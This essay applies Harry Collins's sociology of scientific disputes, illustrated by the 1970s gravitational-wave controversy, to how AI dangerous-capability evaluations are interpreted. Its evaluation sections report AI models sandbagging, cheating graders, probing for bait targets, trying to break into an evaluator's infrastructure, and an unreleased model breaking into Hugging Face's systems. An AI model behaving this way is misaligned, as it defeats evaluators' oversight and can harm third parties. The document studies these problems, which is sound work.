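# How disputes over dangerous AI capabilities are settled: interpretative flexibility in model evaluation

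## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what disputes about it concern

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run such tests on their strongest models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own rules for such risks, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

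Informed people often disagree about what an evaluation's results mean. One reader may take a test as proof that a model is dangerous while another sees little evidence of danger in the same numbers, and further testing does not always resolve the disagreement. Harry Collins, Trevor Pinch and other sociologists of science had already seen this pattern in physics. They studied how disputes over contested experiments ended and found that the data alone did not settle them.

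### Questions, tasks and trials

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a question set, which testers can reuse on every new model. They might describe a virus culture that keeps dying, ask the model what went wrong, and grade its answers against a key written by working virologists. A high score shows that the model can answer correctly, but it doesn't establish that someone reading the answers could grow the virus.

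In an agent task, the model has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps toward a goal. ExploitBench, for example, tests hacking ability. The model starts from a known software flaw and has to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, a model it had not yet released, scored 100%.

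A trial with human participants measures what people manage to do with a model's help. Researchers might recruit volunteers with little laboratory experience, randomly assign them to work with the model or with a search engine, and count how many in each group complete a set of harmless procedures that resemble steps in making a weapon. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time the results are in.

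The trial estimates uplift, which is the increase in what a person can achieve with the model compared with the same person without it. Nobody can be in both conditions at once, so researchers compare groups. They also have to decide what "without it" means, and developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an equivalent document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its suggested baseline for the novel biological weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore provide a lot of uplift over a 2021 search engine but little over a 2023 chatbot.

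Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on relevant examples) and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers have the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the omissions had hidden much. A model may also sandbag, OpenAI's term for performing very differently in an evaluation from how it performs under real conditions. If testers cannot find a way around that, OpenAI proposes to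 assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

Disputes can also concern which version of a model the testers had. Testers examine a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior). The developer may later release a different version under the same name. OpenAI published its first worrying findings about GPT-6 Astra on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), while the model was still in development. It released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Settings can also affect results, even when the weights are identical. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra came from Daybreak Blue, a restricted-access configuration for defensive security work, so they do not describe the default product.

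### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

Developers have tied these tests to capability thresholds, levels of ability defined in advance at which stronger safeguards are due. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey that predates the 2026 revisions. Legislators have since built on these voluntary policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to them.

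Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets two capability levels in each of three areas. A model reaches "High" in biology, for instance, if it gives people with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. High capability requires security controls during development and, for biology and hacking, safeguards against misuse before release. "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what those are. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that OpenAI had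 largely imagined in 2023.

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. A model reaches them by

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind;
- standing in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind;
- having enough access and autonomy inside an important organization, such as an AI company, that sabotage by the model could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe;
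- fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, with AI research as the case that Anthropic tests for.

None of the four is about hacking as such, so a result that puts a model past a line at OpenAI may not put it past one at Anthropic. The consequences of crossing a line also differ. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. For known biological weapons, its own plan includes classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of users who need an exemption, and continual testing of its defenses by trying to break them.

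Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) reserves for the threats that warrant the strictest governance. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but objected that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

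Astra is the best recent illustration of what happens when a developer declares that a model has crossed a danger threshold. On August 7 OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful outcomes) on OpenAI's latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The pause was partly a response to a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that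 hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later, at first keeping the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. The crossing therefore led to weeks of delay, a good deal of extra computing and some restrictions on customers, but it did not prevent the model's release.

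### Three questions that disputes run together

Disputes over whether a model "can hack" or "can help build a weapon" may concern what happened in the test, what the model can do, or whether that ability is dangerous enough to cross the threshold. Each question requires different evidence, and enough of the Astra case is public to distinguish them.

What happened in the test can mostly be checked in the logs, including Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. But a model can cheat to get a recorded success. OpenAI built a version of another hacking test with bait targets around the assigned problem. The company found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get at the bait in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried.

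A perfect score on known flaws might come from memory, so it does not establish that the model has the ability. The flaws, and perhaps working exploits for them, could have been in the training data, a problem that evaluators call contamination. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about, which memory of published exploits is unlikely to explain.

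People can also dispute whether the results meet the threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if, with no human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In the expert assessments that OpenAI described, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from ordinary user access to full control of a hardened operating system. The definition gives no number for "many", so it is unclear whether two such targets, together with the benchmark results, are enough. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence that Astra qualified. That judgment seems reasonable, but a security engineer could accept every exploit and still dispute it.

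The same looseness affects negative verdicts. Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote in February 2026 that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also concedes in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

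People in these disputes often misunderstand each other because they change the question midway. A skeptic who objects that a test is "only a benchmark" doubts that the model has the ability, and a newer or more realistic test might answer that objection. Someone who objects that skilled attackers could already do all this is disputing the threshold for calling the ability dangerous, which a higher score won't resolve.

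### The sociologists' terms

Collins developed his approach largely by studying one case, the physicist Joseph Weber's disputed claim to have detected gravitational waves. Three terms from this work recur below.

A result has interpretative flexibility when competent people can read it in different ways. For example, after the same failed hacking test, one experienced evaluator may conclude that the model is weak and another that the testers gave it poor tools, and both may be reasoning well. A disagreement caused by a mistake, such as misreading a chart, doesn't count. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty across its field, warning that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

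The core set is the small group of specialists on both sides who are directly engaged in a dispute. In AI, these would be the people who build and run the evaluations in question and the critics who know the methods well enough to attack them in detail. Members of the core set tend to be less certain than their audience. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins borrows the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to explain that the further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them.

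Closure is the point at which people stop treating a dispute as open, whether or not everyone agrees. Holdouts may keep arguing for years without anyone answering them. A decision to act is separate from closure and can come first. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on August 7, when by its own account the question of the threshold was still open.

In 1981 Collins set out a three-stage research plan based on these ideas, the Empirical Programme of Relativism. First, the researcher shows the flexibility, usually by interviewing scientists on both sides and recording how each can defend a reading of the same data. Second, the researcher describes which arguments, reputations, further experiments or changes of subject ended the flexibility and brought about closure. Third, the researcher relates that process to the wider society, for example to the field's funding or the interests of governments.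 For AI evaluations, commercial competition and the laws that now refer to developers' frameworks are obvious subjects for the third stage.

*What's wrong with relativism?* (Collins 1998) defends the approach against physicists, but credits one of them, Jean Bricmont, with seeing that the word "relativism" covers two different doctrines. Philosophical relativism holds that the truth of a proposition depends on who interprets it. Methodological relativism is a research rule that explanations of how scientists came to agree should not appeal to the fact that they were right, because nobody could use that fact during the dispute. Pinch calls the methodological version the minimum that the empirical work requires, and reads Collins's 1981 position as much the same. Critics still hold against Collins some early formulations that gave the natural world little or no part in producing scientific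 knowledge, but the case studies do not depend on those formulations.

Applied to AI, the approach is a claim about the short run. In the weeks or months when people have to reach a verdict, the available data are compatible with more than one, so the choice between them depends on something besides the data. The capabilities that evaluators report can still be real. Astra's exploit chain ran on a real browser, and it would have run whatever anyone thought of the Preparedness Framework. The uncertainty can also be temporary, since a later test may remove it. But OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a public release in 27 days, and people deciding on that schedule have to rely on the evidence available in the short run.

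## How the gravitational-wave dispute of the 1970s was settled

Collins built his approach largely on a dispute that began in 1969, when Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint distortions of space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts when large masses accelerate. By about 1975 almost all physicists had concluded that he was wrong, but Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. In 1972 Collins began interviewing the people involved, so his account includes what they thought before the dispute was settled.

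### Weber's bars and his claim

Weber's detector was an aluminum cylinder of about one and a half tons, hung from a wire inside a vacuum chamber. A stack of lead and rubber disks shielded it from ground vibrations. A passing gravitational wave should squeeze and stretch the cylinder by far less than the width of a nuclear particle. A history published by the National Academies explains that the cylinder keeps ringing after the wave has gone, much like a tuning fork. Piezoelectric crystals, which produce a voltage when deformed, turned the ringing into an electrical signal that Weber could amplify and record.

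Heat keeps a bar at room temperature vibrating constantly. Weber ignored vibrations below a set threshold, but noise alone sometimes crosses any threshold. He therefore ran two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and looked for moments when both crossed the threshold at once. Chance would still produce some matches. To estimate how many, his group shifted one record against the other by up to a minute and a half and counted again, since matches between readings from different times could not come from the same wave. In 20.8 days of data published in 1973, the group attributed about 414 matches to chance and took the excess over that number in the unshifted records to be a real signal.

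*Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's main chapter on the case, puts the 1969 claim at about seven events a day. Most theorists thought this was far too many. Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics who later became Collins's chief critic, gives the rate in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) as about a thousand times what calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Producing that much radiation would have burned up the universe quickly.

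Physicists took the claim seriously partly because Weber's events seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, peaking when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the center of the galaxy. James Levine, who helped build one of the rival detectors, recalled that this pattern did the most to persuade him and others to try the experiment. The pattern later disappeared from Weber's data. Franklin considers its disappearance fortunate for Weber, because the Earth does not absorb gravitational waves, so a source at the galactic center should have produced a peak every 12 hours.

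### Detectors that found nothing

Six other groups looked for the waves, and none confirmed Weber's result. Physics Today's *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported on two of them. Levine and Richard Garwin, at IBM, had seen no signals in 18 days of serious data collection. Anthony Tyson, at Bell Labs, had seen none in three months with a bar that responded to a lower frequency.

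The IBM bar weighed only 118 kilograms. In *Absence of gravity wave signals in a bar at 1695 Hz*, Levine and Garwin (1973) expressed the energy of its vibrations in kelvin, the unit of temperature, because heat caused the noise that could hide a signal. In nine days they saw at most one impulse above 537 kelvin. To check that they would have noticed a real impulse, they applied artificial impulses of 600 kelvin to the bar and detected 60% of them.

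Weber replied that the IBM experiment was a poor test of his own. Its bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector, and he thought Garwin had overlooked the importance of controlling its temperature. Garwin had also relied on a single bar instead of looking for matching signals in two. Weber ranked this detector and its 480-kilogram successor as the least sensitive of nine then in operation.

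The two sides also analyzed their signals differently. A bar's vibration has an amplitude *p* and a phase φ (how far the bar is through its cycle), so physicists can plot it as a point with coordinates *x* = *p* cos φ and *y* = *p* sin φ. Heat makes the point wander at random. Weber preferred to look for sudden changes in *x*² + *y*², a measure of the bar's energy. His critics looked for sudden jumps of the point in any direction, including jumps that change the phase but not the energy. Weber conceded that the critics' method was better at detecting the short pulses that most physicists expected. But his own method found more events in his data, sometimes over long periods when the critics' method found essentially none.

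Weber concluded that the real pulses must be longer than his critics assumed. In Physics Today's *More on gravity waves*, an exchange of letters from November 1975, he added that they probably changed frequency as they passed through the detector. A skeptic could conclude from the same comparison that Weber's method was picking up something other than gravitational waves. Collins emphasizes this kind of move. In deciding whether the waves existed, physicists were also deciding what the waves were like, so Weber could defend his claim that they existed by revising his description of them.

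Garwin set out the critics' own complaints about Weber's analysis in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a letter in Physics Today in December 1974. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had discovered a programming error in Weber's latest results. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last tenth of a second of a record, the program counted a match with the other bar's next event, even if that came later. On one four-day tape, the error had created nearly all the supposedly real matches. Weber had also reported an excess of matches between a Maryland bar and one that Douglass ran in Rochester, but one laboratory kept Greenwich time and the other Eastern Daylight Time, so the "matching" signals were four hours apart. Levine had simulated Weber's electronics and found that they would smear a real pulse over several tenths of a second, whereas Weber's excess fell within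 a single tenth.

Garwin also suspected that the Maryland group selected its data. To show how much this could matter, Levine analyzed two streams of random numbers. He cut them into 40 segments, tried three thresholds on each stream, and kept for each segment whichever of the nine combinations gave the most matches at zero delay. Chance should have produced 1,811 matches, with a standard deviation of about 42, roughly the square root of the count. Levine's procedure gave 258 more than that, an excess of six standard deviations.

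Weber admitted the programming error and corrected it, but he denied that it changed anything. He wrote that two of the other laboratories that analyzed the four-day tape had made larger errors than his, and that the corrected tape still showed eight events a day. A year later he put the excess on the same tape at 5.7 standard deviations. He said computing errors had been important "in the politics but not in the physics" of his experiment. Garwin and Weber therefore disagreed about whether the same tape, which several laboratories had copies of, showed a strong signal or the product of a software bug.

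### The experimenter's regress

Collins thought that this stalemate had a general cause, which he called the experimenter's regress. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, gives the fullest version. The argument runs as follows:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, physicists have to build a good detector and look.
2. Building and running a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down. A physicist who follows the published description may still end up with a bad detector.
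3. The only reliable sign of a good detector is therefore that it gives the right result.
4. If detectable waves are reaching the Earth, the right result is a detection. If they are not, it is silence.
5. Whether the waves are reaching the Earth is what the physicists wanted to find out, so they are back at step 1.

The second step depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully put into words. Collins had studied it in a less controversial setting, among physicists trying to copy a new kind of laser. One of them, Harrison, had already built such a laser and knew the experts well, yet he had great difficulty getting the next one to work. But he could always tell whether it worked, because a working laser of this type could vaporize concrete. The builders of gravitational-wave detectors had no such agreed sign. If a bar detected nothing, they could not tell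 whether it was a bad detector or there were no waves to detect.

Weber used the same reasoning in his own defense. In a 1975 interview, which Collins later put online in Cardiff University's *Webquote*, Weber said that he could not remember ever setting up a complex experiment that worked well when he first turned it on. He thought a replication needed someone dedicated enough to keep at it until it worked, and that in the atmosphere of the time few people would go to that trouble to confirm his results. The remark is self-serving, but he was right about complex experiments. The critics did not have full confidence in one another either. Weber found fault with all six of the failed replications, and according to Feiten, other critics of Weber found fault with five of them.

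When Collins asked physicists how they decided whose work to trust, many of their answers had little to do with detectors. They mentioned a researcher's honesty and past failures, the size and prestige of the university, whether the person worked in industry, and even nationality. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have established whose findings were valid, and that the regress had forced the physicists to use other criteria. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may use doubtful criteria when good ones are available if they are lazy, hurried or short of information. The criteria also differ in value, since a history of failed experiments is some reason to doubt the next one but nationality is not.

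### Garwin's campaign

A physicist who found no gravitational waves could either publish a flat denial or report cautiously that there might be no waves, or that the detector might not have been good enough. Collins (1981) argues in *Son of Seven Sexes* that the dispute ended when physicists stopped reporting their results so cautiously. Garwin was the first to publish a flat denial, and his example seems to have encouraged others to do the same.

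Garwin's papers became blunter as the dispute went on. In *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973), he and Levine suggested that either Weber's events of 1969 and 1970 were not gravitational waves, or waves of such number and strength no longer existed in 1973. The second possibility meant that Weber's detections might have been real. By 1974 Garwin was writing that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all". By the end of 1975 he was also calling his own null result conclusive, on the assumption that Weber's published events had been gravitational waves.

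The physicist whom Collins's 1985 book calls "Scientist Q" meant to stop the argument. Collins named him in later work, as Franklin and Collins note in their 2016 chapter. People in Q's group told Collins that they saw no point in building another detector of Weber's type for its own sake. They wanted a result firm enough for a reputable journal, to "try to end it that way". They thought an ordinary paper saying that they had looked and found nothing would have "sunk without trace".

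Garwin also confronted Weber in person. Inside Science describes a June 1974 conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Weber and Douglass sat in the front row. Garwin said that he did not want to embarrass them, and offered to sit down if either would stand up and admit the error. Neither stood, so he gave his talk. According to Douglass, Garwin did this because Weber had once planned to retract the claim and then had not.

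According to Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, the negative results alone did not defeat Weber's claim. Certain scientists also campaigned for agreement on which experiments were competent. Before that agreement, when a bar detector found no signal, the result could be taken as evidence against either the waves or the competence of the person who had built the detector. Once scientists agreed that the detectors that found nothing were good and Weber's were bad, the dispute about the waves was settled too.

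The dispute ended when physicists stopped answering Weber. In 1976 his group published a detailed defense against the charge that it had chosen thresholds to get the result it wanted. It showed the same data at a series of thresholds. At the lowest, where chance produced about 10,000 matches, the excess over chance was 2.1 standard deviations. At the highest, where chance produced 62, it was 3.0, and over part of the range in between it was more than 4. Franklin found that nobody replied to this evidence. The 1976 article received 14 citations, three of them from Weber himself, compared with 149 for a 1970 article of his. Franklin takes the silence to mean that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject, and Collins agrees.

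### Rhetorical closure

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, write that Garwin's experiment was not sensitive enough to challenge Weber's results, yet played a significant part in their downfall. They attribute the experiment to "Quest", another pseudonym, evidently for the same person as Q. Most of the experiment's audience did not know about this weakness, and TIME's *Science* column told the public that the IBM detector was at least as sensitive as Weber's. Garwin would have disagreed that his experiment was too insensitive. He held that a month of data from his second, heavier bar ruled out pulses of the strength that Weber's events implied.

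Pinch and Bijker use the case to illustrate rhetorical closure, in which a supposedly decisive experiment, proof or argument ends a debate without convincing the specialists closest to it. These specialists, the core set, usually know what is wrong with the evidence or argument, whereas the wider community sees only that the matter is settled. Their article also describes closure by redefinition, in which people change the problem instead of solving it.

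The Weber case fits the definition only in part, because most of the core set also turned against him, for reasons of their own. Discussions among specialists suggest that Garwin's experiment was not high among those reasons. Franklin and Collins cite the printed record of a panel discussion on gravitational waves in Tel Aviv in June 1974, where Tyson's account of the experiment takes up about a quarter of one page out of 56. This counts against the view that the experiment itself persuaded the core set, but it is what one would expect if the experiment mainly influenced people outside it.

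Pinch and Bijker give a second, cleaner example. In 1967 Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, reported that the Sun was slightly wider across its equator than from pole to pole. The point of closest approach in Mercury's orbit shifts a little with each circuit, and one of the great successes of Einstein's theory was to explain the full size of that shift. The ordinary gravity of a flattened Sun would account for some of it. Einstein's prediction would then no longer match, and a rival theory of gravity that Dicke had helped to develop might fit better.

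By 1974 physicists had published eighteen major theoretical papers against Dicke's result. Henry Hill then measured the Sun's shape again, and his result, which contradicted Dicke's, received wide attention in the scientific press. This effectively ended the controversy, and people cited Hill whenever the subject came up again. Hill's experiment also had loopholes, but nobody explored them. Other physicists did examine the weak points of his work when he claimed to have found oscillations in the Sun. Physicists probably treated the two results differently because Hill's figure for the Sun's shape supported a theory that nearly everyone already accepted, so few people had a motive to look for flaws in it.

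Rhetorical closure means only that most people accepted the verdict on evidence that the best-informed specialists would have found insufficient. The verdict can still be right. Hill may have measured the Sun correctly, and the waves Weber reported were not there.

### Franklin's objection

Franklin argues in *Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that Collins left out the main reason physicists rejected Weber's claim, which is that the evidence was against it. Weber's critics reported that six detectors had found no gravitational waves. They also exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results, so if one laboratory made a mistake, another had a good chance of catching it.

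Weber's critics also tested his explanations for their null results. One was that their method of analysis was at fault, so they applied Weber's method to their data and still found no events. Another was that the pulses were longer than expected, but Ronald Drever searched for long pulses and found none. Weber had also speculated that a wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detectors far more sensitive than calculations suggested. To test this, Drever's group spent two months sending its own bar pulses that were too weak to detect unless stored energy amplified them, and it detected none. The group then sent five stronger pulses in quick succession. The first should have used up some of the stored energy and so produced the largest response, but the group saw no significant change from one pulse to the next.

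The most important part of Franklin's argument is calibration, which means testing an instrument on a known signal before trusting it on an unknown one. The critics injected pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses when he tried, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. Calibration looks like a way out of the regress at its third step, because a physicist can learn that a detector works from its response to an artificial pulse, without first knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Franklin concludes from this, together with the software bug, the four-hour clock error and the doubts about selection, that the critics' results were "far more credible" than Weber's. He admits that physicists applied no formal rule, such as a maximum number of errors for a credible experimenter. They made a reasoned judgment, which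 he thinks was right.

Collins had anticipated the point about calibration. An artificial pulse is a stand-in for the real signal, and it tests the detector only if it affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. Usually nobody questions an assumption like that, but one physicist objected that an electrostatic push at one end of a bar is different from a wave that acts on the whole bar at once. He built a small rotating bar to disturb his detector by gravity instead. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected even this kind of test, because a nearby rotating mass exerts an ordinary gravitational pull and does not emit the kind of waves in dispute. Weber accepted electrostatic calibration, and Collins thinks this weakened his position unnecessarily. On this account, the pulses broke the circle only because both sides accepted them as a substitute for gravitational waves.

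Collins also says that Franklin has misread him. He claims that a reasonable person could have kept defending Weber for longer, but he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

The two men therefore disagree less about calibration than they seem to. Collins shows that Weber could have rejected the surrogate without contradicting himself, but only by assuming a kind of wave that moved his bars, did not move his critics' bars, and acted on both quite differently from a pulse of the same energy. Each of those assumptions is possible, but a physicist would want an independent reason to believe all of them together, and Weber had little to offer. Franklin grants that the case is unusual. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he writes that the surrogate is clear and unproblematic in most experiments, and that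 physicists work hard to justify it when it is not. If so, Collins's argument applies mainly to attempts to detect something nobody has detected before.

In *Experimental Reproducibility and the Experimenters’ Regress*, the Dutch philosopher Hans Radder (1992) finds Collins's claims too one-sided rather than strictly wrong. "Replication" covers several activities, and Radder distinguishes repeating what an experimenter physically did from obtaining the same result by other means. Most of Weber's critics attempted the second, using bars of different mass, frequency or design, so Weber could always point to a difference. Peter Kafka's group in Munich came closest to the first. It made its experiment as similar to Weber's as possible, applied both methods of analysis, and found no hint of a signal. A null result from a near-copy is much harder to blame on differences in the equipment.

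### How far reasons settled the matter

Much of the evidence against Weber avoids the regress. Physicists could see that two clocks were four hours apart, or that Levine's procedure could produce a signal from random numbers, without knowing whether gravitational waves exist or whose bar was the most sensitive. Franklin is right that these were good reasons to stop believing Weber. But they support only the conclusion in Garwin's letter, that Weber had published no credible evidence. To conclude that no waves of the strength Weber reported were reaching the Earth, physicists needed the null results. They therefore had to judge that the detectors that had found nothing, and the pulses used to calibrate them, were good enough. Collins is right that the data did not determine this judgment.

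He is also right about the timing. The Munich group published its final result, one of the best tests of Weber's claim, in 1978, about three years after the field had decided. The group remarked in the same paper that the non-existence of Weber's pulses had become obvious long before. Weber's threshold data of 1976, which addressed one of the most damaging charges against him, came too late to be seriously considered. It is hard to say that the community weighed all the evidence before deciding, even if the decision was correct and the evidence available in 1975 was already strong.

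Collins's inference from his interviews looks weaker in light of Almassi's argument, in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, that social considerations can themselves be evidence. The experiments alone may not have been enough to end the dispute, but physicists also had reasons to trust some colleagues more than others. It is rational to trust a group's next announcement less after it has mistaken signals recorded four hours apart for simultaneous ones.

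Franklin and Collins have since come closer to agreeing. In their joint chapter they recall that they used to insult each other, and say that hardly anyone can now believe that the acceptance of scientific results has no social component. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about historical method, since Collins relied on interviews and Franklin on published papers, and about what people such as Garwin intended. Both kinds of source are biased, because scientists leave their doubts and grudges out of their papers and may exaggerate them in conversation.

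### Methodological relativism and the detection of 2015

Collins changed his mind about what the case proved. In his early work he thought he was showing that the physical world is a social construct. By 1981 he had decided that this could not be proved. He could show only that nature, or the data that scientists take to represent it, was "not decisive in the short term" while some scientists were still prepared to argue. He says we do not know whether nature forces our conclusions on us in the long run.

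Harry Collins kept methodological relativism as a research rule because sociologists who can always explain a scientific belief by saying it is true have little reason to ask how scientists came to believe it.

The search for gravitational waves went on without Weber. Lindley reports in *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* that, in Tyson's view, the failure of Weber's claim only made other researchers try harder. But some nearly gave up. Rainer Weiss of MIT was developing an interferometer, an instrument that uses laser light to compare distances along two arms. In 1976 he wrote to the National Science Foundation that the atmosphere around such research was skeptical "if not outright hostile", and that he had seriously considered returning the rest of his grant.

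Over the following decades, physicists made about half a dozen further claims to have detected gravitational waves, using detectors more sensitive than Weber's. Collins reports that all of these claims were fiercely disputed and eventually rejected. He found that data alone were not decisive, even when the physicists rehearsed on secretly planted signals. Then, on September 14, 2015, the LIGO interferometers in Louisiana and Washington State registered a signal. Their arms are four kilometers long, and they can measure a change in length of a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. Collins, who was reading the scientists' emails, at first took the signal for another false alarm. By that Thursday he had decided it was "the real thing" and had started writing a book about it. The scientists announced the detection the following February, and no mainstream physicist has seriously disputed it.

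Collins explains this by what changed among physicists, because his methodological relativism rules out saying that the waves were real this time. Physicists now take it for granted that detectable waves arrive, so they can judge a detector by whether it finds them. Like the laser builders before them, they have an agreed sign of success, and the regress no longer troubles them.

This describes the field after it accepted the detection, but it does not explain why physicists accepted in five months what they had rejected on every earlier occasion. In his short essay, Collins treats that explanation more as a task for the sociologist than as something he has completed. His rule forbids him to cite the truth of the claim, but he may cite whatever convinced people at the time, including the sensitivity of the instruments and the checks that the scientists ran before their announcement. Franklin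 accused him of leaving reasons of this kind out of the Weber case.

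## Why one evaluation result supports opposite conclusions

Weber's critics had to get from the output of a metal bar to a conclusion about gravitational waves. Getting from a test score to a conclusion about danger takes more steps. Suppose a model solves 30 of the 40 tasks in a hacking test, and someone concludes that it has crossed a danger threshold. The argument works only if

- the model really did the tasks it got credit for;
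- it did them through an ability that it would also have on similar tasks elsewhere;
- somebody could use that ability to cause harm in the real world;
- the harm is of the kind and size that the threshold describes.

Modest differences at each step add up. A believer in the danger might give each of the four steps a 95% chance of holding if the earlier ones do, and would then be about 81% confident in the whole argument. A skeptic who gives each step 75% ends up at about 32%. Even a team that runs a test flawlessly can draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) calls care over such inferences "interpretative rigor" and lists it separately from rigor in method.

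### From score to performance

A score counts the attempts that a program or a person marked as correct, and the marking can be wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one analysis of its hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time. One model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A skeptic can reasonably ask how many recorded successes came from cheating. Someone who thinks the score shows real ability can answer that testers can read the logs and discard the false successes, and that a model that did break into the grading system would have shown some hacking ability anyway.

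Marking errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between two updates because the grader did not accept the new way it laid out its code. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a good score on them was weak evidence of causal reasoning. New questions are the obvious remedy for contamination, but a skeptic may question how different they are from the old ones.

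An evaluation can report an accurate count of the wrong quantity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and reported that four drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than responses. A reader can work out from the published figures that between 0.3% and 3.1% of such prompts would sometimes draw a harmful response, but not the chance that any one response is harmful, which matters more to a user.

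### From performance to ability

A model may get the right answers through a shortcut that works only on the test. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Harding and Sharadin describe research which found that three simple rules explained most of this success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. A skeptic can suspect a shortcut behind any high score, and someone who believes the model has the capability can reply by varying the tasks until no plausible shortcut is left.

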